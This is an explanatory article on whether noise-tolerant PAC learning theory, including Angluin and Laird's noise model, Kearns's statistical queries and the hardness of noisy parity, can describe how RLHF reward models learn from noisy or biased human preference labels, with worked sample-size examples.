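# Can noise-tolerant PAC learning describe how reward models learn from noisy human preference labels?

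## What is a reward model trained on, and what does PAC learning promise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Engineers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a fair summary. Human raters compare responses and report which is better. The engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those reports so that it can score responses no rater has seen. They then train the AI system to produce responses that score well. Raters get tired, misread things and disagree with one another, so some of the reports the reward model learns from are wrong.

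Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical theory of learning from examples, proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. It lets researchers calculate how many labelled examples a learner needs to have a high probability of labelling nearly all new examples correctly. Other researchers soon extended the theory to examples with wrong labels, and found that a learner can still recover the right rule if the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. How far this result applies to human preference data depends on the kind of mistakes raters make.

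### From a comparison to a trained system

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Engineers take a prompt, sample two responses from the model and show them to a rater. The prompt with its two responses is a comparison, and the rater's report of which response is better is a preference label. The label is supposed to reflect a true preference, which is what the label would be if it contained no error, although people dispute whether every comparison has one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the label as a function of the human, the example and a random noise term, and warn that real feedback differs from this description in several ways.

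OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well-documented case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses at once, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled them all as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in one pass, learning quirks of the sample that did not carry over to new comparisons. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together in a single training step prevented the overfitting.

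The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small part added, a linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. To fit that number to preference labels, engineers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

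where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so out of 100 raters about 73 should choose A. The other 27 choose the response with the lower reward, and in the vocabulary of learning theory their labels count as wrong.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same preference probability of 0.73. Comparisons therefore don't determine the absolute level of the reward, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting all scores so that the demonstrations their contractors had written averaged zero.

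Training then consists of choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For each label the loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which engineers call the logistic loss. In the example above, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. The training procedure adjusts the model to bring the total down, so a label for B pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the rater was right. If B's supporter simply clicked the wrong button, the push is the same.

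In the last step, the engineers optimise the AI system that produces the responses, called the policy. The policy responds to fresh prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how much that difference counts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

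Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the same labels with the same logistic loss, without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to that under the starting model. Several guarantees about noisy labels concern DPO, including one in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024).

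RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference labels are still used where no such check exists, which is also where a wrong label is hardest to catch.

### Probably, and approximately

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted a precise account of how a machine could acquire a skill that nobody had programmed into it. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the idea with a customs officer who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the officer searches every traveller thoroughly and so knows who is smuggling. Afterwards, the officer must rely on a rule based on appearance and behaviour.

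The target is the rule that correctly separates smugglers from other travellers. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the officer will consider, and we assume for now that it includes the target. Travellers are drawn from a probability distribution D, which the officer does not know. The error of a rule h is the probability that h and the target disagree about the next traveller drawn from D.

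No finite training period can guarantee a perfect rule, because some kinds of traveller are too rare to appear in it. The officer therefore sets an error tolerance ε. Angluin and Laird suppose that judging 80% of travellers correctly is acceptable, so ε = 0.2. The training period could also be so unrepresentative that the officer learns a bad rule, and no method of inference can exclude that possibility. So the officer also sets δ, the acceptable probability of such a failure. Wanting to be 98% sure means δ = 0.02.

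A learner PAC-learns a hypothesis class if, for every target in the class, every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m(ε, δ) with the following property. Given m independent examples from D with the target's labels, the learner outputs a rule h such that

P(error of h ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

"Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Valiant used a single parameter for both and remarked that two would be more precise. He also required the learner to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. This requirement is separate from having enough examples, because a sample can contain all the information needed to identify the target even when the search for it is impractically slow.

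The definition of PAC learning assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution D, so the same sample size has to be enough for any stream of travellers. But the officer is tested on the same stream that supplied the training examples. Angluin and Laird note that the rule might not work elsewhere in the country.

### How many correct labels are enough

For a finite hypothesis class the sample size has a simple formula. Suppose the class contains N rules and every label is correct. The learner draws

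m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

examples and outputs any rule that agrees with all of them. The proof takes a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. That quantity is at most e^(−εm), which equals δ/N for the m above. There are at most N − 1 bad rules, so the probability that even one of them agrees with the whole sample is less than δ. The target itself always agrees with the sample, so the learner always has something to output, and with probability at least 1 − δ whatever it outputs has error at most ε.

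With the officer's ε and δ, the formula gives 55 searches for a class of 1,000 rules and 89 for a class of a million. The number of searches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a learner can consider a very large class without needing many more searches. Halving the error tolerance, however, doubles the number of searches.

One easily missed step of the proof, that the target always agrees with the sample, depends on the labels being correct.

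The formula is useless when the class is infinite, as it is when the rules have real-valued weights. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension then replaces ln N. It measures how many different patterns of labels the class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, take the rules "yes inside this interval, no outside it" on a line. They shatter any two points, because some interval contains both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Half-spaces in n dimensions, where the rule is "yes on this side of a flat boundary", have VC dimension n + 1, and a finite class of N rules has VC dimension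 at most log₂ N.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that, leaving aside trivial cases and a mild technical condition, some sample size works for all distributions exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If it equals d, and the labels are correct, then any rule in the class that agrees with

max[ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ]

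examples will do. They also proved that every learner needs a sample that grows in proportion to d, so the dependence on d is real and not a weakness of the proof.

These formulas are a poor guide to how many labels a company should buy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they have 2 to the power of 96 billion possible settings, and the finite-class formula gives about 330 billion comparisons, even at the lax tolerance in the customs officer example. Ouyang and colleagues trained a usable reward model with at most 1.2 million. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that bounds of this general kind can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. The theory is more useful for distinguishing errors that shrink as the sample grows from errors that remain.

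### Comparisons as examples

A preference label is a yes-or-no answer to whether the first of two responses is better. This makes preference learning a classification problem, and its terms correspond to those of PAC learning as follows.

| PAC learning | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Example | Comparison: a prompt with two responses |
| Distribution D | The distribution from which the labelled comparisons come |
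| Target | The true preference on every comparison |
| Hypothesis | The ordering of responses that a reward model induces |
| Error of a hypothesis | The chance that the reward model misorders a new comparison from D |
| Misclassified example | A comparison with a wrong preference label |

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) work out this translation formally in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. They assume a linear reward, where each response has a list of k numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Which of two responses has the higher reward then depends only on which side of a flat boundary the difference between their feature lists falls, so learning the ordering is the same task as learning a half-space. With correct labels, this takes on the order of (1/ε)(k + log(1/δ)) comparisons, and linear programming can find weights that fit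 them in polynomial time. For 10 features and the officer's tolerances, the more conservative formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 2,650 comparisons.

Ge and colleagues measure error against the true preference, and they stress that this differs from the usual practice of testing a model on more labels like those it was trained on. If the labels are noisy, a reward model could predict new labels well and still be wrong about which response is better. It could also order the responses correctly but fail to match some labels because those labels are wrong. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by testing the model on held-out labels from the same raters.

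The translation loses something because the hypothesis in the table is an ordering, while a reward model outputs scores. In the form that carries over most directly to preference data, PAC learning gives a guarantee only about order, and many sets of scores share an order. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 put three responses in the same order as rewards of 1, 2 and 300, but a policy that learns from the scores will favor the third response much more strongly in the second case. Ge and colleagues also proved that, for many distributions of comparisons, the weights themselves cannot be recovered from a reasonable number of random comparisons, even if every label is correct.

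### What one wrong label does

Suppose a learner is choosing between the target rule, "the more accurate response is better", and one other rule, "the longer response is better". On half of the comparisons in D, the more accurate response is also the longer one, so the rules agree, and on the other half they conflict. With N = 2 and the officer's tolerances, the formula gives 24 comparisons, and the rules will conflict on about 12 of them. If the labels are correct, any one of those will eliminate the length rule.

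If a rater mislabels one comparison, the learner has no rule left to output, because it must choose one that fits every label. If the two rules conflict on that comparison, the wrong label favours the longer, less accurate response and eliminates the accuracy rule, while the remaining correct labels eliminate the length rule. If the rules agree on it, the wrong label contradicts both. Angluin and Laird observed that, for finite classes in general, a single erroneous example can be enough to leave no consistent rule.

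*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses false preference labels in robotics. Its learner starts with a large space of possible reward functions and uses each human judgement about a pair of robot movements to cut away the functions that conflict with it. For the case where all judgements are correct, the paper proves a PAC guarantee that the learned reward function will probably predict the human's preference on nearly all new pairs. But a single false judgement cuts away the true reward function, and later correct judgements can't restore it because the space only shrinks. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the cutting rule to tolerate a set share of false judgements in each batch.

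More labels make things worse for this kind of learner. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 are correct is about 29%. With 240 labels, it falls to roughly 1 in 220,000.

Yet the evidence in the two-rule example clearly favors the accuracy rule. With one wrong label among 24, the accuracy rule conflicts with one label and the length rule with about a dozen, and a larger sample would widen the gap. The problem comes from requiring a rule to agree with every label, and a learner that tolerated a few conflicts would avoid it.

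That remedy would fail if the raters shared a taste for long answers and chose the longer response whenever the two rules conflicted. The length rule would then fit every label. It would lead by 12 to 0 after 24 comparisons and by thousands to 0 after a large labelling campaign, and the learner would have no sign that anything was wrong. Both sets of labels contain errors, but a bigger sample helps only with the earlier set.

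## How can a learner succeed when some labels are wrong?

A learner that must agree with every label can fail because of one wrong label. Angluin and Laird's learner instead counts how many labels each rule in the class disagrees with and outputs the rule with the fewest disagreements. They proved that, with enough examples, this rule is probably close to the target even when a large minority of the labels are wrong. Their proof holds only if the wrong labels arise in a particular way.

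### The noise process

In Angluin and Laird's model, a reliable process draws each example from the distribution D. A less reliable process then labels it, giving the correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η. Learning theorists call this random classification noise, and η is the noise rate. In the customs example, the officer occasionally misses a smuggler's contraband or catches an innocent traveller after somebody else has hidden contraband in their luggage.

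The model makes four assumptions about the data:

1. The examples come from D undamaged, and only the labels can be wrong.
2. Each label is wrong or right independently of all the others.
3. The probability of an error is the same, η, for every example.
4. η is less than one half.

The hypothesis class must also contain the target, as in the noise-free theory.

Angluin and Laird note that a noisy transmission line can break the first assumption, because it can change the example as well as its label. The learner then sees examples from a distribution other than D, and a rule that does well on them may do badly on D. The other assumptions matter just as much. If an adversary chose the errors, for instance, the tolerable noise rate would fall from one half to roughly ε.

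### Why the target has the fewest disagreements

Let d be the error of a rule h. The rule can disagree with a reported label in two ways. It can be wrong about an example whose label is right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or it can be right about an example whose label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. (If h and the label are both wrong, they agree.) Adding the two gives

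P(h disagrees with a label) = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target has d = 0, so its expected rate of disagreement with the labels is η. Because η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so every rule with some error has a higher expected rate than the target.

The two rules from the earlier example, "the more accurate response is better" and "the longer response is better", conflict on half of all comparisons. If accuracy is the target and raters err at random on 30% of comparisons, the accuracy rule disagrees with 30% of the labels. The length rule disagrees with 30% of the labels where the two rules agree and 70% where they conflict, which is 50% overall. A few dozen labels will usually be enough to tell the two rules apart.

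A learner can succeed without a second label for any comparison. The wrong labels stay wrong, and the learner never identifies them. The errors average out across different comparisons because a single rule has to account for all of them. For the same reason, the learned rule can be more accurate than the raters. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a learner can still find a rule that errs on 5% of comparisons. That rule would disagree with 32% of new labels from the same raters, and even the target rule would disagree with 30%.

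The identity assumes that the noise rate η is the same for every example. If the rate varies, another hypothesis can match the noisy labels more often than the target does, even when the average rate is below one half, as Angluin and Laird showed with a two-point example.

### How many noisy labels are enough

By the identity, the expected disagreement rate of a bad rule, one with error above ε, is higher than the target's by at least

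s = ε(1 − 2η).

The sample has to be large enough for this gap to show. A bad rule can only win if the target's observed rate comes out at least s/2 too high, or if the bad rule's own observed rate comes out at least s/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, limits the probability of each such accident to e^(−ms²/2) for m examples. For a class of N rules, the learner wants this to be at most δ/(2N). Solving for m gives

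m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

There are at most N possible accidents, one for the target and one for each bad rule, so the probability that any of them happens is less than δ. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner doesn't know η, it can use an upper bound on η in the formula, provided the bound is also below one half.

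Suppose the class has a million rules, and we want to be 99% sure of finding a rule that errs on at most 5% of comparisons. Then N = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, and the formula gives the figures in the fourth column below.

| Noise rate η | Target's disagreement rate | Disagreement rate at 5% error | Labels by Angluin and Laird's formula | Labels by the conflict-counting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
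| 0 | 0% | 5% | 15,300 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 32% | 95,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 41% | 382,300 | 18,400 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 45.5% | 1,529,100 | 73,700 |

Noise multiplies the number of labels a learner needs by 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. This factor is about 6 at a noise rate of 0.3, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45. A company that cut its raters' random error rate from 40% to 30% would need a quarter as many labels for the same accuracy.

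The first row looks high, because the formula from the previous section gives only about 370 labels when there is no noise. The difference comes from the ε² in the denominator, an artifact of the proof. Angluin and Laird report that Laird later found a better bound, in which the sample size grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

A short argument shows why this should be possible. When a bad rule and the target agree about a comparison, a wrong label there counts against both, so it has no effect on which of them is ahead. Only the comparisons on which they conflict matter, and there are at least about εm of those. The bad rule can catch up only if at least half of the labels on these comparisons are wrong, and the probability of that is at most e^(−εm(1 − 2η)²/2). Setting this equal to δ/N gives

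m = 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

which produces the last column of the table. With correct labels it is only twice the noise-free figure.

Like the noise-free theory, these results extend to infinite classes through the VC dimension. Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues (1997), in *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypotheses for Learning with Noise*, proved that for a class of VC dimension V, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements takes on the order of

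V / (ε(½ − η)²)

examples, leaving aside logarithmic factors. They also used a lower bound by Simon to prove that no significant improvement on this number is possible. The steep price of noise near one half is therefore real, and a cleverer learner could not avoid it.

Random label noise at a rate below one half doesn't change which classes a learner can learn from a finite sample. Angluin and Laird cite Laird's proof that these are still the classes with finite VC dimension.

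### When nobody knows the noise rate

The learner can count disagreements without knowing η, but it needs η, or an upper bound on it, to know how many labels to collect. Angluin and Laird showed that the learner can work out a bound from the labels. The target is expected to disagree with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule with more, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class estimates η.

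The bound has to fit between η and one half, and nobody knows in advance how narrow that gap is. Angluin and Laird's procedure therefore guesses 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, halving the remaining distance to one half each time. In each round, the learner draws a fresh, larger sample and finds the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels. The learner stops and uses the current guess as its bound if that rate is below the guess by a safe margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each round.

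Suppose the true noise rate is 0.3. In the first round, the lowest rate should be near 0.3, far above the stopping threshold of 0.125, so the learner continues. In the second round, the threshold is 0.3125, so the learner may or may not stop. In the third round, the threshold is about 0.41, and the learner will, with high probability, stop if it hasn't already. For a class of a million rules and δ = 0.01, the three rounds together take about 14,600 labels.

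The bound can be loose, which increases the number of labels needed. With 7/16 in place of 0.3, the sample-size formula gives about 979,000 labels instead of 95,600. But the lowest disagreement rate in the third round is probably within 1/32 of the true noise rate, so adding 1/32 to it gives a tighter bound and reduces the requirement to at most about 202,000 labels.

This method treats labels that disagree with the best-fitting rule in the class as noise. If the raters all favoured length, as in the earlier example, it would estimate a noise rate of zero, however many labels were wrong.

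No procedure can work when η = ½, because each label is then a fair coin toss whatever the target is. In the identity, 1 − 2η is zero, so every rule has an expected disagreement rate of one half.

When the noise rate is above one half, the labels are informative again, but they indicate the opposite of the target. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, if we know which one we have. We can't tell from preference labels alone. Negating a reward model's scores reverses how it ranks every pair, so a class of reward models usually contains the opposite of each of its members. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time about one reward function gives labels that look exactly like those of a rater who is right 90% of the time about its negative. The assumption that raters are right more often than not therefore has to come from outside the labels.

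### The search for the best rule

Even when the labels contain enough information, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them can be very hard.

Suppose each example is a list of n features, each present or absent, and each rule labels an example "yes" when all the features in some chosen set are present. There are 2^n such rules. For n = 100 and a noise rate of 0.3, with ε and δ as before, the formula with the ε² term gives about 373,000 labels, but there are about 10^30 rules to compare. Angluin and Laird proved that deciding whether any such rule disagrees with at most c labels in a given sample is NP-complete. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and such an algorithm for one would give one for all of them.

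Their proof starts from vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem in which the task is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. Angluin and Laird turn the network into a sample in which each feature stands for a point. Each point gets one example, labelled yes, that lacks only that point's feature. Each link gets n + 1 copies of an example, labelled no, that lacks the features of both its ends. To reject all the examples labelled no, a rule must require at least one feature from each link. Each feature it requires makes it disagree with one example labelled yes. Minimising disagreements therefore means finding the smallest set of points that covers every link.

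This result applies to only one method, and Angluin and Laird found another that works for these rules and a larger family. Their rules are lists of requirements, each involving at most k features. The learner tests each possible requirement separately, rather than comparing whole lists, by looking at the examples that violate it. If the requirement belongs to the target, all of those examples should be labelled no, so any yes labels are errors, and they make up a fraction η of the labels. If the requirement would wrongly exclude many positive examples, the fraction of yes labels is noticeably higher, and the learner discards that requirement. It keeps all the others.

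With 100 features and requirements that involve one feature each, this takes at most 201 tests. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements in the sample, but its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Learning from averages

Angluin and Laird's faster method relies only on proportions in a large sample, not on any individual label. Flipping labels at random changes these proportions in a predictable way. Kearns (1998) turned this idea into a general approach in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*.

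In Kearns's statistical query model, the learner submits queries instead of seeing individual examples. Each query specifies a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a margin of error τ. The reply estimates, to within τ, the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has the property. For the learner to count as efficient, both 1/τ and the time needed to check each property can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from such queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with random classification noise.

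The proof shows how to answer a query about correct labels using noisy ones. Suppose the learner wants to know how often the longer response is the better one, and no two responses have equal length. If the true proportion is P, the noisy labels will favour the longer response with probability

P_noisy = P(1 − η) + (1 − P)η,

so P = (P_noisy − η)/(1 − 2η). If 54% of the labels favour the longer response and the noise rate is 0.3, the true proportion is 0.24/0.4, or 60%. The learner has recovered a fact about the true preferences without correcting a single label.

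Some properties depend on the label for only part of the examples. "Both responses are under 50 words, or the longer one is better" is true of every pair of short responses whatever the label. The learner can recognise these cases by checking whether a flipped label would change the answer, which it can do without trusting the label it has. Let p be the probability that the label matters, and q the probability that the label doesn't matter and the property holds. Then

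P = (P_noisy − ηp − 2ηq)/(1 − 2η).

The learner can estimate P_noisy, p and q from noisy examples. If η is unknown, the learner runs the whole learning algorithm once for each of a series of closely spaced values of η and keeps the rule that agrees best with a large noisy sample.

Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling error. To answer a query to within τ, the learner has to measure the noisy proportion to within about τ(1 − 2η), so the number of labels needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². Chowdhury and colleagues also divide by 1 − 2η in their noise-corrected loss for DPO.

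Many algorithms that fail under noise have a statistical counterpart. For the interval rules on a line, a learner with correct labels can output the shortest interval that contains every example labelled yes, but one false yes far from the others would make that interval much too long. Kearns's statistical version, which also works for boxes in many dimensions, cuts the line into slices that are equally likely to contain an example. It then estimates how often the label is yes in each slice, and a single false label hardly changes these estimates. At a noise rate of 0.3, about 70% of the labels are yes in slices inside the interval, and about 30% in slices outside it.

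Kearns found that almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels could also be learned from statistical queries. One such class, flat boundaries, is especially close to preference learning, because Ge and colleagues showed that learning a linear reward from comparisons amounts to finding a flat boundary between feature differences. Kearns gave a simple method for learning boundaries that pass through the origin when the examples are spread evenly in all directions. A trial boundary's error is then proportional to the angle between it and the true one. If a trial boundary disagrees with 40% of the labels at a noise rate of 0.3, the identity gives an error of 25%, or an angle of 45 degrees. Measuring this angle for several trial boundaries locates the true one. Real comparisons are rarely so evenly spread, and Kearns cites two later papers with more general solutions.

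Kearns also weakened the assumption of a constant noise rate by letting an adversary set a separate error probability for each label, and even make a long run of labels certain to be wrong. The average error probability must stay below one half, and the adversary must fix the whole sequence of probabilities before seeing any examples. Kearns proved that the same classes remain efficiently learnable, essentially because the learner can shuffle the sample. The result therefore still holds if raters become careless late in the day, as long as the comparisons they see then are no different from the ones they see in the morning. The proof doesn't apply if raters make more mistakes on harder comparisons.

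Reward-model training also works with averages, because each update follows the average slope of the logistic loss over a batch of labels. But neither Angluin and Laird nor Kearns proved anything about minimising that loss. Their theorems show that noisy labels contain enough information to learn from and that certain algorithms can use it, but not that a neural network trained in the usual way will.

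### The parity exception

Angluin and Laird ended their paper with the open question of whether any class of rules is feasible to learn from correct labels but infeasible to learn under some reasonable level of noise. The leading candidate is the class of parity rules. Under a parity rule, the label is "yes" when an odd number of the features in a hidden set are present.

Parity is easy to learn when every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and the learner can solve the equations by elimination. Elimination fails when some labels are wrong because it adds equations together, which compounds the errors. The sum of k labels is wrong whenever an odd number of them are wrong, which has probability ½(1 − (1 − 2η)^k) at noise rate η. At a noise rate of 10%, the sum of 20 labels is wrong 49.4% of the time, so it is almost useless.

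Statistical queries don't help either. Kearns proved, without relying on unproven assumptions about computation, that no learner can efficiently learn parity from them. If the examples are uniformly random and the hidden set is chosen at random, the correct answer to any query is nearly the same for almost every hidden set. With 100 features, the standard deviation of the answer across hidden sets is at most about 4 × 10^(−16), so a learner would need an extremely precise answer to learn anything about the hidden set.

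This rules out one route to learning noisy parity, but others might exist. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives an algorithm that is slightly faster than exponential. It runs in polynomial time when the hidden features are all among roughly the first log n × log log n of the n features. That restricted class still can't be learned efficiently from statistical queries, so Kearns's condition is sufficient for noise-tolerant learning but not necessary.

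Progress on the general parity problem has been modest since then. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the running time of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm as 2^(O(n/log n)), with a similar number of examples. It also describes a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer, at 2^(O(n/log log n)). *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (September 2026) still listed polynomial-time learning of noisy parity as an open question.

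Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), the problem is widely conjectured to be hard even at a noise rate of about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this conjecture a foundational assumption of cryptography, and say that whether it can be derived from more basic assumptions is a central open question.

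Conjectures of this kind sometimes fail. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that an AI system had found a quantum algorithm for two structured lattice problems that newer encryption schemes depend on. Noisy parity is a different problem, but it resembles the broader family those two belong to.

Parity is hard to learn from averages because, when examples are uniformly random, knowing all but one of the hidden features still leaves the odds of either label at 50–50. Preferences between AI responses are probably different. If people tend to prefer accurate responses, a learner can detect that tendency in the average label even if it ignores every other feature.

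## Do preference labels meet the assumptions of the noise model?

Angluin and Laird's guarantee requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that raters err more often the closer two responses are in quality. Reward modelling also relies on these errors as evidence of how much better one response is than another, whereas in PAC learning errors are an obstacle.

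### Errors gather near ties

Write Δ for the gap between the rewards of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the lower-reward response with probability

η(Δ) = σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ).

This is one half at a tie and approaches zero as the gap widens. The third column below gives 1/(1 − 2η)², the factor from the previous section by which noise multiplies the number of labels a learner needs.

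| Reward gap Δ | Chance of a wrong label | Multiple of labels needed | Average reward lost by trusting one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.2 | 0.14 |

At a gap of 0.1, raters pick the better response only slightly more often than chance, and a learner would need about 400 times as many labels as with perfect raters. But showing the worse response loses only 0.1 of reward. At a gap of 3, a mistake loses 30 times as much reward but happens a tenth as often. The last column multiplies the gap by the chance of an error. This product peaks at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3.

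Bradley–Terry noise meets the assumption that each label is wrong less than half the time, except when two responses tie exactly. The correct ordering therefore still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. Under a constant noise rate η, each misordered comparison adds 1 − 2η to a rule's expected disagreements. Under Bradley–Terry, it adds tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. This is close to Δ/2 for small gaps, so counting disagreements penalises mistakes on close comparisons roughly in proportion to the gap. However, the error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half, which is a difficulty in the general theory of varying noise rates.

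All of this is reassuring only if raters find comparisons hard because the responses are nearly equal. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes these comparisons from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) equal the reward gap times an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer shown.

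Suppose a fluent response contains a subtle error that lowers its reward by 3, and the attention factor is 0.1. If no habits affect the raters, the log-odds are 0.3, and about 43% of raters choose the flawed response. A Bradley–Terry fit would rate the two responses as nearly equal. Trusting one rater, however, loses almost 1.3 of reward on average, more than four times the most it could lose if the Bradley–Terry model were true.

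### Disagreement as a measurement

Random classification noise would describe raters who always recognise the better response but sometimes click the wrong button, reversing a fraction η of their labels at random. The chance that a label favours response A over response B is then 1 − η if A has the higher reward and η if B does, whatever the size of the gap. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same label probabilities as rewards of 1, 2 and 300, so even with unlimited labels we could learn only the order of the responses.

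Bradley–Terry raters reveal more. If a fraction P of them prefer A to B, the formula for P can be turned round to give the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P/(1 − P)].

A 73% majority means a reward gap of 1, and a 95% majority means a gap of about 3. If a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, these gaps determine every reward, apart from a constant added to all of them. The unit of reward depends on how inconsistent the raters are. If the log-odds of every choice doubled, the estimated gaps would double too, even if people cared no more about the differences.

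Noisy labels can thus be more informative than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point about Boltzmann noise, the general name for Bradley–Terry-style randomness, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They add that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to choose the best action. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the agent should gamble, and if it is worth 9, the agent should play safe. Noiseless raters who compare outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels can't be used to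 tell the two cases apart.

In principle, a learner could work out the value of winning from how often Bradley–Terry raters mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to a win. They would do this about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. But if a rater also clicked the wrong button once in a thousand comparisons, those errors would far outnumber the mistakes the learner needs to count.

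Knox and colleagues call this reliance on structured noise "an undesirable crutch", because noise usually represents human error and the method depends on people erring in one very specific pattern. Their alternative assumes that raters judge by regret, meaning how far a decision falls short of the best one available. Such raters would favour the gamble whenever it was the better bet, even if it lost. Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret identify the best behaviour with or without noise. But for two complete responses to the same prompt, their model reduces to the usual one, so it offers no new way to learn how much better one response is.

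The objection is serious because the Bradley–Terry pattern is an assumption that data can contradict. If it holds, the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C must equal those of preferring A to C. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. The departures were small, but larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.008). Describing the votes with a single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The votes also came from many prompts and voters, and combining them could produce such departures by itself.

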